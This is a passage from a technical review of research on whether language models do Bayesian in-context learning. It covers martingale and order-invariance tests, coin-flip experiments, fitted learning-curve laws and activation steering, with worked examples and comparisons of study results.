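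The claim that a language model is Bayesian does not, by itself, rule out any predictions, because it can be made true of every language model. Multiplying a model's successive predictions gives a probability for every possible text. If we treat that distribution as the only latent and give it a prior probability of 1, the model is a perfect Bayesian predictor, whatever it predicts.

One way to make the claim testable is to fix the prior before looking at the behaviour. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues did this in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (2025). In small-scale experiments, they used the training mixture as the prior and tested transformers on prompts from outside the mixture. The transformers were less prone than the exact posterior to settle on a single component of the mixture. They also combined rules from training in cases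 where the posterior was undefined. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference based only on the training data explains this behaviour. A defender could add the combinations to the prior, but the critics object to choosing a prior after seeing the results.

Exchangeability is another restriction. Suppose a predictor gives a coin's first flip even odds and gives each later flip a 0.6 probability of repeating the previous one. It assigns 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 to heads, heads, tails and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 to heads, tails, heads. No prior over coin biases can give different probabilities to two orderings of the same flips, although a prior over Markov chains can. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti*, base their account on exchangeable sequences and treat pretraining as the source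 of the prior. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian predictor must also meet the no-drift condition described earlier, which *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses as a test.

A claim about latent inference can also restrict how evidence accumulates. If the latents are fixed and the examples are independent, each example changes the log-odds between two tasks by the same average amount. A task that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and gains 2 nats per example reaches even odds after about 3.5 examples. If a different opening sentence raises the starting odds to 1 to 10, the task reaches even odds after about 1.2 examples, but each example should still add 2 nats. A change in the prior therefore shifts the learning curve sideways without changing its slope. If the slope also changes, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

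### What finite baselines can contribute

A baseline with a finite set of latents cannot supply a language model's prior. But close matches between a network and a baseline, like those Panwar and colleagues found, show that ordinary training can produce nearly exact posterior predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the network. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* points out that such matches do not show that training itself performs Bayesian updating on the weights. They also do not show that language models behave the same way.

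Finite baselines also help researchers decide what to look for in larger models. For example, if a model uses the prompt to identify a task it already knows, wrong answers in the examples should do limited harm, because the inputs still help to identify the task. A model that learned the mapping from scratch would learn the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the limited-harm claim for sufficiently distinct tasks.

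Averaging can also be compared with selection, as in the test of the argmin rule on regression mixtures. Feder and Urbanke contrast their pooled Bayesian predictor with an earlier construction in which a transformer runs several statistical procedures on the context and uses validation to choose among them.

Xie and colleagues tried one such test on GPT-3, using a passage-completion task. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five long ones, even though the test passages were short. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is less than one percentage point and has no error estimate.

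A third use is to provide counterexamples to general claims. Müller and colleagues challenge the view that language models merely match patterns, or are "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of their training text. The sloped sine described earlier shows that a predictor fitted to training patterns can produce a new combination of them. It isn't evidence of reasoning, since averaging familiar curves is enough to produce it, and it doesn't show that all new combinations come from averaging. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a companion to the paper by Ujváry and colleagues, suggests that transformers both fit the training mixture and learn general algorithms.

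### Supplying the prior in the context

If the prior is unknown, another option is to make it part of the input. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, each sequence begins with 20 datasets of 50 points, followed by the target dataset. Every dataset has its own latent, and all the latents in a sequence come from the same prior, which changes from one sequence to the next. If $\lambda$ describes the prior, the ideal prediction is

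$$p(y \mid x, D, D_{\text{prior}}) = \int p(y \mid x, D, \lambda)\,p(\lambda \mid D, D_{\text{prior}})\,d\lambda$$

where $D$ is the target data so far and $D_{\text{prior}}$ is the set of extra datasets.

In the one-dimensional regression problem, the extra datasets should inform the prior over the weight. With a noise variance of 0.25 and the single target example $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$, a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance 1 gives the estimate $(\mu + 2)/5$. This estimate is 0.4 if the weights in the extra datasets cluster around 0, and 1.2 if they cluster around 4. In the second case, a predictor that mistook the extra points for target data would estimate nearly 4.

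Zhu and colleagues checked for this mistake in logistic regression by keeping five target examples fixed and changing the extra datasets. The network's predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor that knew the true prior than to those of one that pooled all the data. In linear regression with priors from the training range, the network's KL divergence from the exact predictions was negligible at every context length.

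The model's failures also resembled those of a Bayesian predictor that infers $\lambda$ from the same datasets. When training included only priors close to normal, both coped with moderately heavy tails but did badly when the tails were so heavy that the prior had no mean. This agreement is more informative than a match on familiar priors, where many methods could do well.

The method lets an experimenter control the prior without writing a formula for it, which is attractive for language models. But Zhu and colleagues trained their network on sequences in which special tokens separate the extra datasets from the target. A language model without such training might pool the extra datasets with the target. The network's predictions also still depend on implicit assumptions from training about how priors vary and how the datasets relate to each other.

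An experiment on air temperatures shows that extra datasets can hurt predictions when that assumption fails. The extra datasets came from the same region as the target data but from different periods. When the training data covered all of 2019, two extra datasets lowered the test loss from −2.02 to −2.33 nats, and the improvement was the same size on data from 2020. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second, the extra datasets raised the loss from −0.39 to 7.13 nats. A variant that ignores the order of the extra datasets was much more robust, but they still raised its loss from −0.58 to −0.20.

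## Testing pretrained language models against a Bayesian reference

A pretrained language model's prior is unknown, but a researcher can choose a task whose likelihood is known. If a prompt lists flips of one coin, for example, only the prior over the coin's bias is unknown. The researcher reads the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails", rescales them to sum to 1, and compares them with the predictions of Bayes' rule as the prompt gets longer.

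The simplest way to deal with the unknown prior is to assume one, usually the uniform prior. A mismatch may then mean only that the model has a different prior. Fitting the prior avoids this problem but uses up some of the data. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.70 before any flips and 0.75 after one head. If its prior is a beta distribution (a two-parameter family that includes the uniform prior), these two numbers determine it. Bayes' rule then fixes every other prediction, such as 0.69 after heads, heads, tails and 0.23 after ten tails. Only these other predictions test the model. A researcher can also avoid assuming or fitting a prior by testing for a property that holds under every prior.

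### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the no-drift condition described earlier, which is a property of this last kind and follows from exchangeability in two steps. Let $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ be the flips, with 1 for heads, and suppose the model has seen the first $n$. If its predictions are exchangeable, swapping the next two flips changes nothing, so heads is equally probable on both:

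$$p(Z_{n+1}=1 \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+2}=1 \mid Z_{1:n})$$

By the rules of probability, the right side is also the average of the prediction the model will make one flip later:

$$p(Z_{n+2}=1 \mid Z_{1:n}) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(Z_{n+2}=1 \mid Z_{1:n+1}) \mid Z_{1:n}\right]$$

The current prediction therefore equals the expected next one. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

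The derivation does not depend on the prior, so a model that violates the property cannot be applying Bayes' rule with any prior over coin biases. It could still be applying Bayes' rule with a prior over Markov chains, as in the earlier example where each flip repeats the previous one with probability 0.6. After a head, the probability of heads is 0.60 on the next flip and 0.52 on the one after, so a Bayesian predictor with such a prior could fail the test. To exclude this possibility, Falck and colleagues stated in each prompt that the observations were independent draws from one distribution.

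The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. In the coin task, each model was given 20, 50 or 100 flips and generated 200 continuations, each either half or twice as long as the context. One statistic compared the share of heads in the first and second halves of the continuations. Another checked whether the correlation between generated flips depended on how far apart they were, which it should not. The reference was the range of values that a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior would produce. Replacing that prior with a very lopsided one barely changed the range.

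Given 50 flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. When the data were normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even though the continuations were only half as long as the context. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task in which the prompt listed patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

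A third test measured how much the continuations differed from each other. For a Bayesian predictor, this spread shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, because more data leave less uncertainty about the coin. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis of Bayesian in-context learning is false. That seems right for exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data. The longer continuations are weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian prediction, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues also make this point, and kept the continuations short for that reason. The failures on short runs of normally distributed numbers are harder to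 explain this way.

### Coin flips in text

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion using small open models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families. They first measured each model's predictions without any example flips, using 50 phrasings of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the models without instruction tuning, which mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever bias was stated. Listing flip results worked better. Three flips improved the predictions noticeably, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. In the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

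To study the updates themselves, they changed the coin halfway. The first 50 flips had a bias of 0.75 and the next 50 a bias of 0.25. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed coin and has a uniform prior would end near 0.50, since it counts all the flips equally. The models moved further towards the new bias, so Gupta and colleagues fitted an update that shrinks the old counts by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each flip:

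$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + [\text{heads}], \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + [\text{tails}], \qquad p(\text{heads}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The brackets equal 1 if the flip landed that way and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. With a smaller $\gamma$, the combined weight of all past flips levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which works as a memory length. The next table gives the fitted $\gamma$ and, in brackets, the memory length in flips.

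| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (2.0) | 0.31 (1.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (8.4) | 0.47 (1.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (3.2) | 0.91 (11.2) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2) | not reported |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 (1.5) | not reported |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight and attribute most deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updates. The table doesn't support this well. At $\gamma = 0.47$, the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined. They also report that instruction tuning generally lowers $\gamma$, but it raised $\gamma$ for Mistral, and they compared only three pairs of models. However, the experiment may exaggerate how much the models forget, because the coin did change, and a Bayesian predictor that allowed for changes would also discount old flips.

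Discounting makes predictions depend on the order of the flips. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a uniform prior, the probability of heads is 0.44 after heads, heads, tails and 0.81 after tails, heads, heads. Yet this predictor passes the martingale test. From 0.44, the probability would rise to 0.72 after another head and fall to 0.22 after another tail, and the average of these, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.44 again. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that predictions are exchangeable, although the derivation above shows that exchangeable predictions always pass.

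*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used a coin with a fixed bias to test seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and predicted the next one by choosing between labelled options. Swapping the labels and averaging the results cancelled any preference for the first or second option. The reference was the exact posterior mean under a uniform prior, with no fitted parameters. Predictions generally moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three biases (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) more clearly. But the smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0 or 1.

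Discounting can't explain the second error, because once the prior has faded, a discounted prediction still equals the coin's bias on average. A more likely cause is that the models treated the question as a request for the best guess. For a coin with a bias of 0.75, the best guess is always heads, and training that rewards correct answers pushes the probability of that guess towards 1, as in the reward formula discussed earlier. Some of the overconfidence may therefore be reasonable for a model giving its best guess.

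Samanta and colleagues also tested inferring a latent variable separately from using it. Each model read 50 film ratings from a user of one of four types, with the films' names hidden, and then predicted that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve to match. The Bayesian reference used each type's full distribution of ratings, while the models received only averages, so the models were bound to do somewhat worse.

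### Bayesian on average over orderings

If a model's predictions depend on the order of exchangeable examples, at least some of them must be wrong. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this and ask how much it costs. Let $b$ be the exact Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's predictions over orders. Then

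$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J$$

where $J$ is never negative and is zero only if order makes no difference to the prediction. It is the extra loss from using one order instead of averaging over all of them.

For example, after two heads and two tails, a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.50. Suppose a model predicts 0.60 if the last flip was a head and 0.40 if it was a tail. Half of the possible orders end in a head, so the model's average prediction over orders is also 0.50. But its prediction for each order is off by 0.10, which gives an excess loss of 0.029 bits, all of it in $J$.

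The equation is true of any predictor, so whether language models are nearly Bayesian depends on the measurements. Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform guess into each prediction before scoring it. For Qwen2.5-7B after 256 symbols, the average divergence from the Bayesian prediction was 0.020 bits for coins and 0.039 bits for a source with four symbols. For the 14B model, the averages were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. For the coins, this amounts to an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points in the probability of heads.

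They regard these excess losses as small, which is true in absolute terms. But the losses are four to seven times as large as the Bayesian predictor's own regret after 256 flips, the roughly 0.003 bits it still loses by not knowing the coin's bias. In regression with one input, where the 7B model had to predict the next digit of a number, the divergence fell from 0.388 bits after 25 examples to 0.131 bits after 100.

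Chlon and colleagues also tested whether a non-Bayesian rule would match the models better. Predicting from observed frequencies alone gave a worse match, especially in short contexts, where that rule assigns zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. This is a fairly weak alternative to test against. They also tested a rule that adds one to each count, which they class as frequentist, but for a coin that rule is the exact Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior.

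The decomposition also gives users a reason to query the model with several orders of the examples and average the results when the order is irrelevant. On average, this cannot increase the divergence. If order carries meaning, as in a story or a ranked list, averaging would lose information.

### Fitting the learning curve

Coins are convenient, but language models mostly do tasks whose likelihood is as unknown as the prior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fit both. They assume that every example has the same probability $P_m$ under task $m$. After $n$ examples, a task with prior $\rho_m$ has a posterior weight proportional to $\rho_m P_m^n$, and averaging over tasks gives the probability of the next example:

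$$p_n = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

Suppose the task in the prompt has a prior of 0.01 and gives each example a probability of 0.9, while the alternatives give it 0.1. The formula then gives the next example a probability of 0.11 with no examples in the prompt, and 0.17, 0.46, 0.80 and 0.89 after one, two, three and four examples. The curve is S-shaped because the posterior weight of the right task is negligible at first, then grows ninefold relative to the alternatives with each example.

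The version they fit to data replaces $n$ in the exponents with $Kn$, where $K$ is a fitted efficiency. They justify this by noting that examples vary in length and informativeness. But unless $K$ is 1, evidence counts for more or less than the fitted probabilities imply. When $K$ is below 1, this is the fractional posterior described earlier.

They first tested the law on small transformers trained on GINC, a synthetic dataset from Xie and colleagues. When fitted to whole learning curves, the law did about as well as three non-Bayesian formulas, but it extrapolated better. After fitting to the first 5% of each curve, its error on the rest was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve. The fitted priors were roughly uniform, as they should be for GINC.

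The four laws are harder to tell apart on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and harmful requests. The average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law and between 16.0% and 16.8% for the other three, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but that they have not proved it.

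The Bayesian law has the advantage that its parameters can be interpreted, at least if the law is right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fits suggest that instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but that enough examples could still bring the behaviour back. In the GINC experiments, however, training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed the probabilities within each task as well as the priors, and all four formulas fitted worse afterwards.

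### Steering as a change of prior

A stricter test would change the prior and leave the evidence alone. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, try to do this from inside the model. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. They compute the vector by subtracting the average activations on one kind of prompt from those on another, and then vary its strength $m$. Because the vector is the same whatever the context contains, they treat it as a shift in the prior. The log-odds of the target behaviour after $N$ examples should then be

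$$b + a\,m + c\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the initial log-odds, $a$ the effect of steering, $c$ the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ the rate at which extra examples lose force. All four numbers come from fitting.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including three harmful ones such as psychopathy. Each prompt contained up to 128 answered questions about whether the speaker would make a certain statement, and the researchers measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the probabilities at others. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes to make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

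This crossover prediction can be illustrated with the hypothetical values $b = -6$, $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The log-odds reach zero when $\sqrt{N} = 6$, which takes 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. A modest change in steering can therefore make a long prompt suddenly effective.

The correlations are good evidence that steering and examples add up in log-odds, but weaker evidence for Bayes' rule. The formula is an ordinary logistic regression on $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$, and a constant added to the log-odds could equally represent a fixed piece of extra evidence. If the examples were independent, each would count equally and $\alpha$ would be 0, but Bigelow and colleagues had to let the evidence grow more slowly. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and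 steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

### Task representations in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the posterior in the activations of 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as translating English into French or giving antonyms, and built task vectors as they had for their small synthetic networks. As a prompt accumulated examples of a familiar task, the activations moved towards that task's vector. When the researchers changed the task unnaturally, for instance by altering the answers according to an odd rule, the activations stayed almost orthogonal to the familiar tasks' vectors. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers, except in Gemma-3-4B.

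They then applied the method to the persona data. With three personas, the weight on the correct persona in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 after 128 statements. This looks like a posterior, but nobody can calculate the exact one, and Yan and colleagues call the evidence qualitative. If the other two personas share the remaining 0.05 equally, the 128 statements changed the log-odds by only 3.6 nats, or 0.03 nats per statement. That seems very little for statements written to express a particular personality, so the weights may track the posterior without being equal to it. Unlike the experiments on the synthetic networks, those on pretrained models included no interventions, so they don't show that the models use these weights.

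### Why the verdicts differ

The studies that reject Bayesian behaviour and those that support it mostly measured different things.

| Study | Prior | Property tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Any prior over independent draws | No drift in generated data | Mostly held for short runs of coin flips, otherwise often failed |
| Gupta and colleagues | Beta distribution | Rate of updating when the coin changes | Old flips discounted, often heavily |
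| Samanta and colleagues | Uniform | Size of each update | Right direction, wrong size |
| Chlon and colleagues | Beta distribution with both parameters 1/2 | Extra log loss | 0.011 to 0.020 bits for coins |
| Arora and colleagues | Fitted | Shape of the learning curve | Fits about as well as non-Bayesian formulas |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Fitted, then shifted by steering | Whether prior and evidence add up | They do, but evidence grows too slowly |

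A predictor that gives somewhat more weight to recent flips could produce nearly all of these results. Its predictions don't drift, so it passes the martingale test, but it fails order invariance and its log loss is slightly too high. Its uncertainty also stops shrinking as the context grows, which would help explain why Falck and colleagues found that uncertainty narrowed slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Whether such a predictor counts as Bayesian depends on which of these properties the term requires.

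The studies still differ on the size of the discount. By a rough calculation, the Qwen models' excess loss on coins would imply a $\gamma$ of about 0.94 for the 7B model and 0.96 for the 14B model if discounting were their only error. Both values mean a longer memory than Gupta and colleagues found in any model they tested. But the studies used different models and prompts, and the coin's bias changed halfway through in only one of them. Testing the same models on both kinds of coin would show whether they discount earlier flips more when the bias changes.

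The evidence against exact Bayesian prediction is therefore strong, at least for these models. Approximate Bayesian prediction has the best support for simple sources with a known likelihood, where the errors are measurable and moderate. When researchers fit both the prior and the likelihood, a good fit mainly shows that learning curves are S-shaped.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that are several generations old, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and even *BayesBench*, published in July 2026, used models from 2024. *BayesBench* found that errors shifted from updating too little to updating too much as models got larger, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from these results to newer models.

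Models that reason at length before answering would also need a different measurement. These studies mostly read the next-token probability directly. In a reasoning model, that probability depends on the preceding reasoning, so an experimenter would have to sample many chains of reasoning and average over them. A match with the Bayesian reference would also be harder to interpret, because the model could recognise the problem, recall that the answer under a uniform prior is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, and calculate it. This would be correct Bayesian inference, but it would be little evidence as to whether pretraining had produced an implicit posterior.

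### Predictions for language models

Feder and Urbanke suggest how their four synthetic tests might carry over to language models:

- When the parts of a document share hidden structure, a model should use the rest of the document to predict what follows a word it is seeing there for the first time.
- Copying what followed an earlier occurrence of a word should begin to help only after a certain amount of text, which depends on how strongly each word constrains the next.
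- On text unlike the training data, part of the extra loss should remain however long the prompt is.
- After a change in the middle of a text, a model should adapt only as fast as a posterior that assumes no change.

They expect the correspondence to fail where the pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because the network then has no well-defined Bayesian predictor to imitate. Their tests used only synthetic sources and networks with at most 26 million parameters, so they did not test any of these predictions on language models.

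Gupta and colleagues did not design their changing-coin experiment to test the last prediction, but its results count against it. Their models adapted faster than a posterior for a fixed coin would. A defender could reply that ordinary text often changes topic or speaker partway through, so a prior learned from text should allow for changes. This is plausible, but it changes the reference after the result is known. A fair test would first estimate how often such changes occur in the training text, then use that estimate to predict how quickly the model should forget.
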